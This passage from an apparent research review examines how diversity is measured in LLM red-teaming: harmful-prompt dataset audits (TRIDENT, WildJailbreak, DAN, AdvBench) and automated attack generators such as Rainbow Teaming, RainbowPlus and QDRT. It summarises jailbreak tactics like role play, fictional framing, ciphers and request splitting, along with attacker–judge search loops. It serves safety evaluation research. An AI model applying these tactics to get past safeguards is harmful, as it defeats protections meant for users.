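RedTopic also had an advantage because its training rewarded raising the Llama Guard score that the researchers later used to evaluate it. When they added that reward to CALM's training, CALM's topic diversity rose from 1.07 to 3.64 and its success rate fell from 82.7% to 51.75%. A less circular check is how evenly the successful attacks are spread over a list of hazard categories. RedTopic had the most even spread of the programs that work without a list of topics, with a reported 21% gain in entropy. This advantage is much smaller than the topic scores suggest, although the two scales are not directly comparable. Comparing the programs shows that similar word-overlap scores can accompany very different topic scores, but it is weaker evidence of how much more varied RedTopic's topics are.

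### Variety of changes to a seed request

Rewritten prompts will score as diverse if the seed requests cover many topics, even if the generator makes the same change to every seed. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by measuring the changes themselves. Its method, PersonaTeaming, has a language model rewrite seeds from the viewpoint of an invented person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. PersonaTeaming builds on RainbowPlus, a later method related to Rainbow Teaming.

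For each successful prompt, they subtract the embedding of the seed from the embedding of the prompt. The result is a list of numbers that represents the change. They then calculate the straight-line distance between the changes for every pair of successful prompts and take the average:

seed distance = average, over all pairs, of |(prompt₁ − seed₁) − (prompt₂ − seed₂)|

The researchers call this a measure of "mutation distance", but it records how much the prompts' moves from their seeds differ from one another, not how far each prompt has moved. Suppose two seeds have embeddings (0, 0) and (5, 0), and adding the same fictional frame to both moves them to (0, 3) and (5, 3). Each has moved by 3, but the moves are identical, so the seed distance is 0. If the second had moved to (5, −3) instead, each would still have moved by 3, but the score would be 6. A generator that rewrites every request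 drastically, but always in the same way, therefore scores low, as it should if the aim is to measure the variety of attack styles.

In an experiment with GPT-4o as the target, adding the political strategist persona to RainbowPlus lowered the word-based diversity score from 0.61 to 0.49 but left the seed distance almost unchanged, at 1.66 against 1.65. Adding a stay-at-home mother instead left the word-based score almost unchanged, at 0.60, but raised the seed distance to 1.85. A later paper, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), tested six target models and offers an explanation for the strategist's result. All prompts written for one persona share elements tied to that persona, and Self-BLEU, which the researchers calculate from single words, picks up the repetition. They still use Self-BLEU as their main diversity score, to match earlier work.

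Subtracting the seed removes much of its topic from the calculation, and some prompt generators use a projection to remove the goal from an embedding for a similar reason. The remainder is the attack style only if the rewriting preserves the intent, and it often doesn't. In one of the 2026 paper's examples, the seed is a request for an argument that women are less intelligent than men, and RainbowPlus turns it into a question about race. The difference between the two embeddings then includes a change of target as well as style. Seed distance can support the claim that a generator changes its seeds in varied ways, but supporting a claim about style also requires checking that each prompt keeps its seed's intent.

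Deng and colleagues calculate a second distance by subtracting the most similar unsuccessful prompt instead of the seed. They intend it to capture the small differences that turn a refused prompt into a successful one. But the most similar unsuccessful prompt may have come from a different seed, and a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The difference between the two prompts may therefore have nothing to do with why one of them worked.

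### Embeddings that ignore content

An embedding that responded to style and ignored content would measure style more directly. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained models for this purpose on Reddit posts. Each training example had three posts, two by one author and one by another. The model learned to place the two posts by the same author closer together, on the assumption that people write in a fairly consistent style. But authors also have favourite subjects, so a model can learn to match posts by subject instead. To prevent this, the researchers took the second author's post from the same conversation as one of the first author's posts, so that matching by subject would give the wrong answer.

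They tested whether the models matched sentences by style or by content. Given an informal sentence, for example, a model had to choose between an informal sentence about something else, which was the correct answer, and a formal paraphrase of the original. Random guessing would be right half the time. RoBERTa, the language model they started from, was right in only 5% of cases because it almost always chose the paraphrase. Training raised this to 24% with no control for subject, 32% when the third post came from the same discussion forum and 42% when it came from the same conversation, so even the best model chose the paraphrase more often than not. They note that the test is hard because a paraphrase usually shares many words with the original.

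Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, argue that Reddit conversations control for content only loosely. They had GPT-4 write pairs of near-paraphrases that differ in one of 40 style features, such as formality, misspelling or the use of emojis. On the same kind of test, their two models averaged 29% and 31%, against 22% for the earlier model. The earlier model scored below the 42% reported above mainly because Patel and colleagues weight five features equally, whereas nearly 90% of the original test concerned formality and complexity. Both generations of model did well on formality, at about 70%, but poorly on most other features. To see how well the method extends to unfamiliar styles, they also trained on only 34 of the 40 features, and the average fell from 31% to 22%.

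These models may be of limited use for harmful prompts, because the features they learn mostly concern wording. The 40 features include misspellings and formal language but not false authority or fictional framing. Wegmann and colleagues also found that their best model grouped posts by details such as the type of apostrophe or a missing full stop at the end. A collection that combined prompts from several sources could therefore score as varied in style just because punctuation differs between the sources. The published tests of both models use ordinary sentences, and none appears to use harmful prompts.

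*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the closest work on harmful prompts. It separates a prompt's goal from its framing, which correspond roughly to intent and attack style. The researchers used requests from existing safety datasets to build pairs of prompts with the same goal in different framings, and pairs with different goals in the same framing. They trained a small module that converts a language model's internal activity into two lists of numbers. Training makes the first lists more similar for prompts with the same goal, and the second lists more similar for prompts with the same framing. It also discourages overlap between the two lists and requires that together they contain enough information to reconstruct the original activity.

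Farzam and colleagues detect jailbreaks by using the framing list to flag prompts whose framing looks unusual, and they report better detection across several families of language models. This suggests that the list contains information about attack style, which has not yet been shown for the Reddit-trained models on harmful prompts. The average distance between framing lists might therefore serve as a diversity score for style, but it would first need a test like the one for RedTopic, with sets that vary only in goal or only in framing. Some goals make no sense in some framings, so the researchers don't try to remove all overlap between the lists. As a result, a score based on framing alone would probably still respond a little to intent.

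## Audits of existing harmful-prompt datasets

In TRIDENT, Wu and colleagues compared six published datasets with their own on vocabulary, intent and attack tactics. The datasets rank differently on each dimension, and sometimes the ranking on a single dimension depends on how it is measured.

The six datasets come from different sources. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers talked to a language model and tried to get harmful answers. WildChat is a log of real conversations with ChatGPT, from which Wu and colleagues kept only the harmful requests. Language models generated most of the rest. AART combines key elements within each risk category, Safe-RLHF builds on sample prompts, and AttaQ draws on older datasets, toxic prompts and Wikipedia's descriptions of crimes. WildBreak is the audit's name for WildJailbreak, which Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) present in *WildTeaming at Scale*. It combines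 requests written by GPT-4 with tactics from chat logs.

### Rankings on each dimension

To measure intent, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write down the malicious intent of each prompt. GPT-4o proposed narrower categories within Llama Guard's 14 hazard categories and removed those that were too similar, which left a list of 100. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the intents by this list, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the result. (The list printed in the paper has 116 entries by a simple count, which would raise the highest possible entropy from 6.6 to 6.9 bits.)

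For tactics, they used the labels from *WildTeaming at Scale* and published the share of prompts with each of the ten most common labels. A prompt can have several labels, so the shares don't add up to 1. Their sum is the average number of these ten labels per prompt.

| Dataset | Source | Self-BLEU | Intent entropy (bits) | Effective number of categories | Tactic labels per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
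| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 0.04 | 5.51 | 46 | 0.92 |
| WildChat | User logs | 0.04 | 5.56 | 47 | 1.25 |
| AART | Generated | 0.13 | 5.19 | 37 | 1.45 |
| AttaQ | Generated | 0.08 | 5.08 | 34 | 1.81 |
| Safe-RLHF | Generated | 0.06 | 5.25 | 38 | 1.62 |
| WildBreak | Generated requests, tactics from logs | 0.05 | 5.49 | 45 | 2.78 |
| TRIDENT-Core | Generated | 0.04 | 6.21 | 74 | – |
| TRIDENT-Edge | Generated, then disguised | – | – | – | 2.59 |

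HH-RLHF, WildChat and TRIDENT-Core have equally varied wording as measured by Self-BLEU. But TRIDENT-Core's prompts cover the equivalent of 74 equally common categories, compared with 46 and 47 for the other two. WildBreak has the most tactic labels and leads the six older datasets on eight of the ten tactics, yet it ranks fourth on intent. AttaQ has the second-highest number of tactic labels among the older datasets but the lowest intent entropy of all. Choosing a dataset by its tactics could therefore give a developer a relatively narrow range of requests.

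Even among measures of vocabulary, the top-ranked dataset varies. TRIDENT-Core has the highest type-token ratio, at 0.18. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words recur, so the researchers also averaged it over short stretches of text. WildBreak then leads by 0.56 to 0.55. WildChat ranks first on a third measure, the lexical diversity index, with 46.22 to TRIDENT-Core's 38.65.

The choice of category list has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues also give the share of each dataset's prompts in each category of two shorter lists from other papers, one with seven categories and one with eight. The entropies in the last two columns below follow from those shares.

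| Dataset | 100 categories | 7 categories | 8 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Core | 6.21 | 2.71 | 2.94 |
| WildChat | 5.56 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| HH-RLHF | 5.51 | 2.08 | 2.18 |
| WildBreak | 5.49 | 2.47 | 2.66 |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.25 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| AART | 5.19 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| AttaQ | 5.08 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

TRIDENT-Core ranks first under all three lists, but WildChat falls from second to fourth and then fifth, while WildBreak rises from fourth to second. Under the seven-category list, 55% of WildChat's prompts are sexual. WildChat probably does well on the long list because that list divides sexual content into ten entries, such as sexual fantasy and raunchy humour, over which these prompts can be spread. In terms of the chain rule, WildChat has little entropy across broad topics but a good deal within its main topic.

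### Crowdworkers, users and generators

The sources also differ in topic. Under the seven-category list, violence accounts for 55% of HH-RLHF, 67% of Safe-RLHF, 78% of AttaQ and 86% of AART, but only 9% of WildChat. Harmful prompts in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are often sexual. A likely reason is that crowdworkers and generators are used to produce requests a model should refuse, and crime is an obvious topic for these, while chatbot users ask for what they want, which is often erotica.

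This makes logs a better guide to what people request but a poor source of rare and serious requests. A test built only from WildChat's harmful prompts would contain little about weapons or fraud, while one built only from AART would underrepresent the requests people make most often.

Language models generated both the dataset with the highest intent entropy, TRIDENT-Core, and the one with the lowest, AttaQ. The generator's instructions and starting material therefore seem to affect the range of intents more than whether a machine wrote the prompts. AttaQ's use of crime descriptions may explain part of its tilt towards violence.

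The audit also cannot isolate the effect of the source, because it covers only one crowd-written dataset and one log, which also differ in their dates, in the models people were talking to and in how the harmful prompts were selected. A second crowd-written dataset with different instructions might look quite unlike HH-RLHF.

Some gaps would not appear in any of the audit's columns. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate harmful-prompt datasets. They point out that institutions in the Global North create most of the datasets, that the prompts are mostly in English, and that a dataset without prompts about migrant communities, for example, can leave harms to those communities unexamined. A dataset could cover all 100 of TRIDENT's categories evenly and still have this gap, because the categories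 describe kinds of harm and mostly don't specify who is harmed.

### Tactics from chat logs

Jiang and colleagues wanted tactics that ordinary users had invented, since earlier lists came from researchers or programs. They began with single-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. To remove plain requests, they sent the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training. They kept about 16,850 prompts whose answers Llama Guard judged harmful.

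The researchers identified 35 tactics by hand from about 200 of these prompts. For each prompt in the full set, GPT-4 then extracted the plain request, matched the rest of the prompt to known tactics or described new ones, and quoted the words that showed each tactic. Finally, the researchers merged tactics whose definitions had similar embeddings, which reduced 105,438 examples to 5,688 clusters. The tactics they consider new include opening with a content warning and presenting the harm as humour.

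By this method, the prompts from logs contain an average of 6.26 tactics each, compared with 1.77 in a sample from HH-RLHF and 2.07 in one from Safe-RLHF. Safe-RLHF also ranks above HH-RLHF in TRIDENT's audit. But Jiang and colleagues kept only prompts that had succeeded against a model, so the 6.26 average applies only to successful attacks. The WildChat prompts in their study average 6.93 tactics each, far more than the 1.25 labels in TRIDENT's audit, which covered harmful WildChat requests in general and counted only ten tactics.

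The number of clusters is harder to interpret. The logs supplied 16,854 prompts and HH-RLHF only 500, and a larger sample will usually contain more tactics even if its prompts are no more varied. Dividing by the number of prompts gives 0.34 clusters per prompt for the logs and 0.77 for DAN, but this ratio favours small samples because tactics repeat more often as a sample grows. A fair comparison would draw the same number of prompts from each source.

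It is also unclear how much the 5,688 clusters differ from one another. LMSYS-Chat-1M yields 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903. If these counts use the same clusters as the combined total, only 741 occur in both logs. Users of the two services may have invented mostly different tactics, or the clustering may have split one tactic into many because GPT-4 described it in different words each time. People would need to compare pairs of tactics from different clusters to decide between these explanations.

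WildJailbreak's prompts are synthetic. GPT-4 generated 50,050 plain harmful requests from a list of 13 risk categories. Mixtral and GPT-4 then rewrote them using two to seven tactics each, which gave 82,728 disguised requests after filtering. The dataset also has about 129,000 harmless prompts to discourage models from refusing too much. Its attack styles come from users and its topics from a list, which fits its high rank for tactics and middling rank for intent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten prompts don't fully resemble real ones and may share patterns typical of the models that wrote them.

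### Jailbreak prompts shared online

The DAN prompts come from *Do Anything Now*, a study of methods that people published for getting past safeguards. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags users had given them. A shared jailbreak prompt is typically a wrapper that a user can put around any request, so a collection of them can have a wide range of attack styles but hardly any topics or intents.

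Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into another and linking those that were similar enough. This produced 131 groups, about 91% of which had fewer than nine prompts. The larger groups include prompts that give the model a new persona and prompts that set the conversation in a fictional world.

The method groups prompts by wording, so a role-play prompt rewritten from scratch would probably land in a different group despite using the same tactic. Jiang and colleagues, who counted tactics, found 510 clusters in 666 prompts from the same project. The 131 groups are families of similar texts, and the 510 clusters are the parts from which people assemble those texts, so neither figure is the true number of attack styles in the collection.

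Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each of 13 areas restricted by OpenAI's usage policy, such as fraud, hate speech and legal advice. They put each of these 390 questions inside each of 55 jailbreak prompts, five from each of the 11 largest groups, and asked each combination five times. This produced 390 × 55 × 5 = 107,250 samples that cover only 390 intents.

### Weaknesses of the TRIDENT audit

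The tactic labels are the least reliable part of the audit. AttaQ does not focus on jailbreaks, but 46% of its prompts have the label "indirect reference", which is meant for prompts that replace harmful words with pseudonyms or coded language. The same label applies to 44% of Safe-RLHF, well above WildBreak's 30%. Another label, for requests that describe the harm in softer terms, applies to 40% of AttaQ and 32% of WildChat. One of the ten tactics is simply a polite tone. People are often indirect or polite without trying to deceive anyone, and a language model used to label tactics may count this as one.

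Labels for more elaborate techniques separate the datasets better. Only 1% to 5% of prompts in the five datasets without deliberate jailbreaks place the harmful request inside another task, compared with 18% in WildBreak and 23% in TRIDENT-Edge. Role play separates them less clearly, occurring in 17% of WildChat prompts and 23% of WildBreak prompts. Some of the role play in WildChat is probably not an attempt to jailbreak the model, but the two are hard to tell apart: Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts have embeddings close to those of ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character.

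Adding up the ten labels, as in the table above, therefore overstates the variety of tactics in plainly worded datasets. Without the labels for indirect reference and softer wording, AttaQ's total would fall from 1.81 to 0.95 and WildBreak's from 2.78 to 1.90. WildBreak's total would then be twice AttaQ's, up from about 1.5 times.

GPT-4o-mini alone assigned the intent labels, and the paper doesn't compare its choices with a person's. Three language-processing specialists graded 50 items from each dataset on how malicious the request is, how clear the language is and how good the accompanying refusal is, but their grading rules don't cover whether a prompt is in the right category. Some categories, such as "Sex Education Material" and "Clinical Depression", are not malicious aims, so a dataset's entropy rises when it includes prompts that many developers would not want a model to refuse.

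The auditors also built TRIDENT, the dataset that came first in their audit. Its pipeline starts from the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard. For each category, a language model without safety training writes scenarios and invents characters, then adds more characters connected to the first ones. The model writes the requests in these characters' voices. The pipeline then removes requests that Llama Guard classifies as safe, and finally those whose BLEU similarity to an earlier request is too high.

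The audit grades datasets against a list of 100 categories, which is organized under the same 14 headings. A dataset built to cover those 14 should do well on this list, which HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had never seen. TRIDENT-Core also leads on the two shorter lists, but the size of its lead on this one, 74 effective categories against 47, is less certain.

The BLEU filter gives TRIDENT-Core a similar advantage on Self-BLEU, since it removes the repetition that the score measures. Even so, TRIDENT-Core only ties with HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers wrote the prompts, and WildChat, where ordinary users did.

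The audit also doesn't show that any single dataset is best on every measure, because it scores TRIDENT-Core, with 26,311 requests, on vocabulary and intent, and TRIDENT-Edge on tactics. The filter for successful disguises left TRIDENT-Edge with 18,773 requests and may have made its intents less evenly spread than TRIDENT-Core's. Sorting TRIDENT-Edge by the same 100 categories would show whether it did.

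The results for WildBreak may have a similar flaw, since Wu and colleagues may have measured vocabulary mostly on one part of the dataset and tactics on another. If so, WildBreak's scores don't describe a single set of prompts. In the vocabulary comparison, its prompts average 24 tokens, the shortest of all seven datasets. That is plausible for WildJailbreak's plain requests, which are often a single sentence, but the disguised example that Jiang and colleagues print has more than 70 words. The tactic figures look like those of disguised prompts, since 58% of the prompts are labeled as using softer wording and 53% as using moral justification.

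### Repeated requests in AdvBench and HarmBench

Category counts don't show whether the prompts within a category ask for different things. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined this in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used test sets. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a threshold. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were duplicated at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% at 0.99.

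GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, served as the baseline. At a threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench's prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94% of a GSM8K sample of the same size. HarmBench does much better, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at that threshold, but only 3.5% of its baseline is duplicated.

Golchin and Wetter attribute the repetition to stock phrases such as "without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions", which complicates their conclusion that each group of duplicates has one malicious intent. Requests for different crimes can share a stock phrase, just as the phishing and football prompts shared most of their words. This is a serious concern at 0.85 and a smaller one at 0.95 or 0.99. The baseline isn't ideal either, because mathematics problems usually contain a small story with its own names and objects, whereas AdvBench's prompts are short commands.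 Still, the printed examples include groups of prompts that plainly ask for the same thing, so some repetition of intent seems certain.

The researchers left topic diversity out of their analysis because they think most dataset builders already handle it. TRIDENT's audit suggests otherwise for other datasets, since 86% of AART's prompts fall under violence in one list of categories. The two may disagree because they define good coverage differently. A dataset can cover every category on a list and still have most of its prompts in one of them. SORRY-Bench criticizes this kind of imbalance in earlier test sets.

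Repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench also affects later work, because other researchers use their prompts as seed requests. Golchin and Wetter count more than 5,700 papers that cite the two sets or their main derivatives. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that some practitioners repurpose existing datasets instead of writing new prompts. If a developer writes two seeds with the same intent in 20 attack styles each, all 40 prompts have that one intent.

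### Two large collections from 2026

Two collections from 2026 differ in their main source of variety, which is attack strategies in one and harmful intents in the other. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied each of 912 strategies from WildJailbreak to each of 125 seed requests from an existing benchmark, producing 114,000 prompts. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco assembled 7,826 harmful intents and attacked models with four families of methods.

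One of Franco's families has six fixed disguises, such as encodings, ciphers and splitting a request into pieces. Applying these to every intent gives 7,826 × 6 = 46,956 prompts, which can be compared directly with the larger collection. The entropies below treat all seeds, intents, strategies and disguises as distinct.

| Collection | Requests | Styles | Prompts | Entropy of request | Entropy of style | Total |
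|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 125 | 912 | 114,000 | 6.97 | 9.83 | 16.80 |
| Franco, fixed disguises | 7,826 | 6 | 46,956 | 12.93 | 2.58 | 15.52 |

The totals differ by just over one bit, but Franco's set has about 6 bits more for requests and 7 bits fewer for styles. The collection of 114,000 prompts is good for comparing strategies, but would provide little information about requests outside its 125 seeds. Franco's set is better for finding which requests a model handles badly.

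The entropies of request and style are both upper limits. Hossain and colleagues' strategies can combine several tactics, so two of the 912 may differ by only one tactic. Some of Franco's 7,826 intents may be close paraphrases, as many of AdvBench's prompts are. Checking for near-duplicates among the intents and among the strategies would show how much lower each entropy should be.

Franco's other three families can't be counted as styles in the same way, because each is a procedure that can produce many attack styles. One has a language model rewrite each request using methods of persuasion, and the other two also revise their prompts in response to the target model's answers. The procedures also produce different prompts for different target models, so an audit of the prompts would have to be repeated for each one.

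Hossain and colleagues had six language models vote on which of 14 kinds of cyberattack each seed belongs to, and every version of a seed keeps its label. Voting guards against one model's errors better than TRIDENT's single labeller does, but not against errors that all six models share. Each seed appears in all 912 strategies, so style and topic vary independently by design. Because every category is a form of cyberattack, a seed about self-harm or hate would have no suitable label.

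Franco's ten categories range from privacy to child safety and divide into 55 subcategories, each with between 28 and 599 intents. An average over all intents therefore gives the largest subcategory 21 times the weight of the smallest. Averaging within each subcategory first would weight all subcategories equally, but the smallest one's average would be based on only 28 intents.

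## Experiments with automatic prompt generators

Franco's adaptive attacks belong to a family of programs in which an attacker language model writes a prompt, a target model answers it, and a judge model scores how harmful the answer is. These programs can produce thousands of prompts, but an attacker that learns only from the judge's score tends to find one prompt that works and repeat it with small changes. Researchers have tried to prevent this by sorting prompts into a grid of topics and attack styles, and by giving the attacker many separate goals while rewarding it for varied style.

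### Why success alone leads to repetition

Attackers are usually trained with reinforcement learning, which makes successful prompts more likely. Suppose an attacker can generate two prompts, one framed as satire that works 90% of the time and one using role play that works 80% of the time. Using each half the time gives an average success rate of 85%, and any other mixture also falls below 90%, so a reward for success alone favours using only the satire prompt.

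The attacker can end up repeating one prompt even if two prompts work equally well. A prompt that happens to succeed early becomes more likely, so the attacker tries it more often and collects more rewards for it, until it has displaced the other.

Beutel and colleagues found that plain reinforcement learning almost eliminated the diversity of their attacker model's prompts. Given an example attack and no further training, the model wrote prompts with an average diversity of 0.24, but only 1% of them succeeded. After reinforcement learning, 96% succeeded and diversity fell to 0.02. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* reports a smaller loss of diversity. Before reinforcement learning, its attackers' prompts covered 60%, 69% and 73% of the possible combinations of topic and style, depending on the target model. After training to elicit harmful answers, they covered 58%, 58% and 68%. That training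 also penalised the attacker for moving far from its starting point, which probably limited the loss.

GFlowNets, another training method, train the attacker to produce each prompt in proportion to its reward. In the example above, the attacker would use satire 53% of the time and role play 47%. However, the method doesn't distinguish a new tactic from a new wording. If the attacker could produce 100 near-copies of the satirical prompt, each would count as a separate prompt, and role play would almost disappear. A reward for varied wording has a similar weakness, as the results for CALM showed.

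### A grid of topics and attack styles

Rainbow Teaming doesn't train the attacker at all. Samvelyan and colleagues adapted it from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of a single overall winner. To fill the 100 cells of its grid of risk categories and attack styles, the program repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random prompt from the grid and a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
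2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target model, and have a judge compare the answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer keeps the place.

The program might rewrite a plainly worded fraud request as a slang request about weapons. It compares prompts only within a cell, so a highly successful role-play prompt about fraud cannot replace a weaker slang prompt about weapons. GPT-4 judged 92% of the prompts in the grid successful after 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B. Borrowing prompts from other cells helped, since the program did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells.

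A full grid guarantees an even spread of labels, but the prompts can still be very similar. With one prompt in each of 100 cells, the labels always have 6.6 bits of entropy, half from category and half from style. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the wording filter in step 3, the labels stayed just as even, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the program reused its best prompts in many cells. The success rate also rose, from 92% to 99%, so the filter makes the prompts more varied but less successful.

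Near-copies can fill different cells partly because the categories overlap and partly because a prompt's labels come from the instructions given to the rewriting model. Samvelyan and colleagues choose each prompt's cell in advance to avoid needing a classifier, which might make mistakes. When Llama Guard evaluates the finished grid, it counts an attack as successful only if the answer violates the assigned risk category. The evaluation has no comparable check for attack style, so a prompt in the "Uncommon Dialects" column may contain no dialect.

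### The missing axis for intent

The grid doesn't control which intents appear in a row. If each intent belongs to only one risk category, a full grid can hold from 10 to 100 intents with the same labels. Keeping one prompt per cell also discards intents. If a prompt about forged cheques draws a more harmful answer than the phishing prompt in its cell, it replaces the phishing prompt, which may also have been a successful attack.

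Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their open-ended search is less likely to find a prompt for a specific behaviour, such as writing a fake news article about a particular public figure. They also tested a version with an axis for intent, using 100 specific harmful behaviours from the JailbreakBench benchmark, each in ten attack styles, to give 1,000 prompts. Llama Guard judged 66 of the prompts successful, covering 41 behaviours. The benchmark's own classifier accepted only eight, covering seven behaviours. In the main experiment, Llama Guard judged about 95% of the prompts for Llama 2-chat 7B successful.

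Much of this gap probably comes from how specific the goals are. In the main grid, a fraud prompt succeeds if the answer helps with any fraud, so the search can settle on whichever fraud the target is most likely to help with. When the behaviour is fixed, the search can't switch to an easier one. The method still did better than PAIR, which repeatedly revises a prompt for one goal. With the same rewriting model, PAIR's 2,000 prompts produced 14 successes across 11 behaviours, as judged by Llama Guard. But a success rate above 90% for a grid is not the chance that a particular harmful request will succeed.

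### Many prompts in each cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. A judge model scores each new prompt by the probability that the target's answer is unsafe, and the prompt enters the cell if its score exceeds 0.6, so it doesn't have to be compared with every prompt already there. The program also writes 20 candidates per round. After 1,000 rounds, it had collected an average of 6,370 to 10,418 prompts, depending on the target, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

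RainbowPlus averages roughly 64 to 104 prompts in each of its 100 cells. Each cell could therefore contain many intents, but it is unclear whether it does. Dang and colleagues report a diversity score of about 0.84 for both programs, measured as 1 minus Self-BLEU. Because Self-BLEU takes a long time to calculate for large sets, they scored a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best prompt in each cell, which leaves out about 98% or more of the prompts. The full collections would probably score lower, because Self-BLEU tends to rise with the size of a set. Sorting a sample of prompts from one cell by intent would be more informative.

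RainbowPlus also had much higher success rates. With seeds from one dataset, 87% of the prompts in its full collection succeeded against Ministral 8B, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming. Its selection method may have raised its score, because the program chose prompts with a small version of Llama Guard 3 and the researchers evaluated them with a larger version, which may make some of the same mistakes.

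In a separate test, Dang and colleagues used the 400 requests in HarmBench as seeds and counted each request at most once, however many of its rewrites succeeded. The average success rate over 12 target models was 81.1%. This measure is closer to a count of intents than a percentage of prompts would be, but any unsafe answer counted as a success, even if it did not fulfil the original request. RainbowPlus can also change a request's intent when rewriting it, as in the example from Deng and colleagues.

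### Attackers trained for each cell

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT) combines a grid with reinforcement learning. The grid crosses Llama Guard 3's 14 hazard categories with 11 attack styles, giving 154 cells. The styles resemble those of Rainbow Teaming, with plain requests added as an eleventh. The program divides the styles among four attacker models and periodically reassigns each style according to what the attackers tend to produce.

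For every attempt, the attacker receives a category and a style. Its reward is a product:

reward = probability of the assigned category × probability of the assigned style × harmfulness of the answer

Judge models estimate all three probabilities. If each is 0.9, the reward is their product, 0.73. If the attacker repeats a successful role-play prompt when the assigned style is slang, the style probability might fall to 0.1 and the reward to 0.08. Reusing one prompt in every cell therefore gets a low reward, which addresses a problem in Rainbow Teaming, where style labels are not checked.

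The table shows the share of cells that each method covered on three target models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning for harmful answers | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Rainbow Teaming's coverage is surprisingly low here, given that Samvelyan and colleagues filled their grids. In this comparison, though, judge models decide which cell a prompt belongs in. If a rewriting model is asked for an uncommon dialect but produces ordinary slang, the prompt goes in the slang column and the dialect cell stays empty. This way of assigning prompts could explain part of the difference, as could a larger grid or a different setup.

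A cell counts as covered even if its prompt draws a harmless answer, so the researchers also add up the harmfulness scores of the best prompt in each cell. On Llama-3.1-8B, the total was 102.2 for QDRT and 64.2 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Dividing these totals by the number of covered cells gives averages of about 0.69 and 0.72, so QDRT's advantage on this model came entirely from covering more combinations. QDRT's average was also lower on Gemma (0.62 against 0.72) but higher on Qwen (0.86 against 0.78).

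QDRT had an advantage in this evaluation because the judges that scored it had also supplied its training rewards. To check how much this mattered, the researchers had a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, label the attack styles again. On Llama, QDRT's total fell from 102.2 to 96.2 and GFlowNets' from 80.2 to 71.7, but QDRT remained first on all three targets. This is good evidence that its variety of styles doesn't depend on one judge's labels. The researchers didn't repeat the check for risk categories, where Llama Guard 3 was the judge in both training and evaluation.

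The paper's stated aim is "goal-driven diversity", but its goals are combinations of category and style, so an attacker isn't rewarded for varying its intents within a category. Adding an intent axis would reward this, but someone would have to list the intents in advance, and with 50 in each category, the grid would grow from 154 cells to 7,700.

### Separating the goal from the style

Beutel and colleagues also supply the goals in advance, much as TRIDENT supplies invented characters, but they don't use a grid. Their jailbreak experiment used 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing, all from an older dataset of harmful requests. Each goal comes with a yes-or-no criterion that a judge model applies to the target's answer. The attacker, a model about the size of GPT-3.5, receives the goal and an example attack that is usually ineffective. It then makes five attempts against GPT-4 Turbo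 in training and ten in testing, with access to its earlier attempts each time.

The attacker's reward depends on success, on how closely the first attempt resembles the example attack, and on how much later attempts differ from earlier ones. It also penalizes length, because an attacker can raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text. The researchers multiply these parts so that the attacker cannot earn a high reward while neglecting any of them.

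Varied goals alone didn't produce varied styles. In one pair of attacks from the paper, the prompts target different groups of people but both ask for a satirical newspaper column. An ordinary embedding distance would give such a pair credit for the difference in subject. To reward differences of style instead, Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each embedding that corresponds to the goals:

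style part = a − aP, where P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ

Here a is the embedding of an attack, written as a row of numbers. The columns of Q are directions calculated from the example attacks for all goals in the current training batch, and aP is the part of the embedding that lies along those directions. Subtracting aP from a leaves the style part, which the goals do not explain. The diversity reward is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the style part of the new attack and those of earlier attempts.

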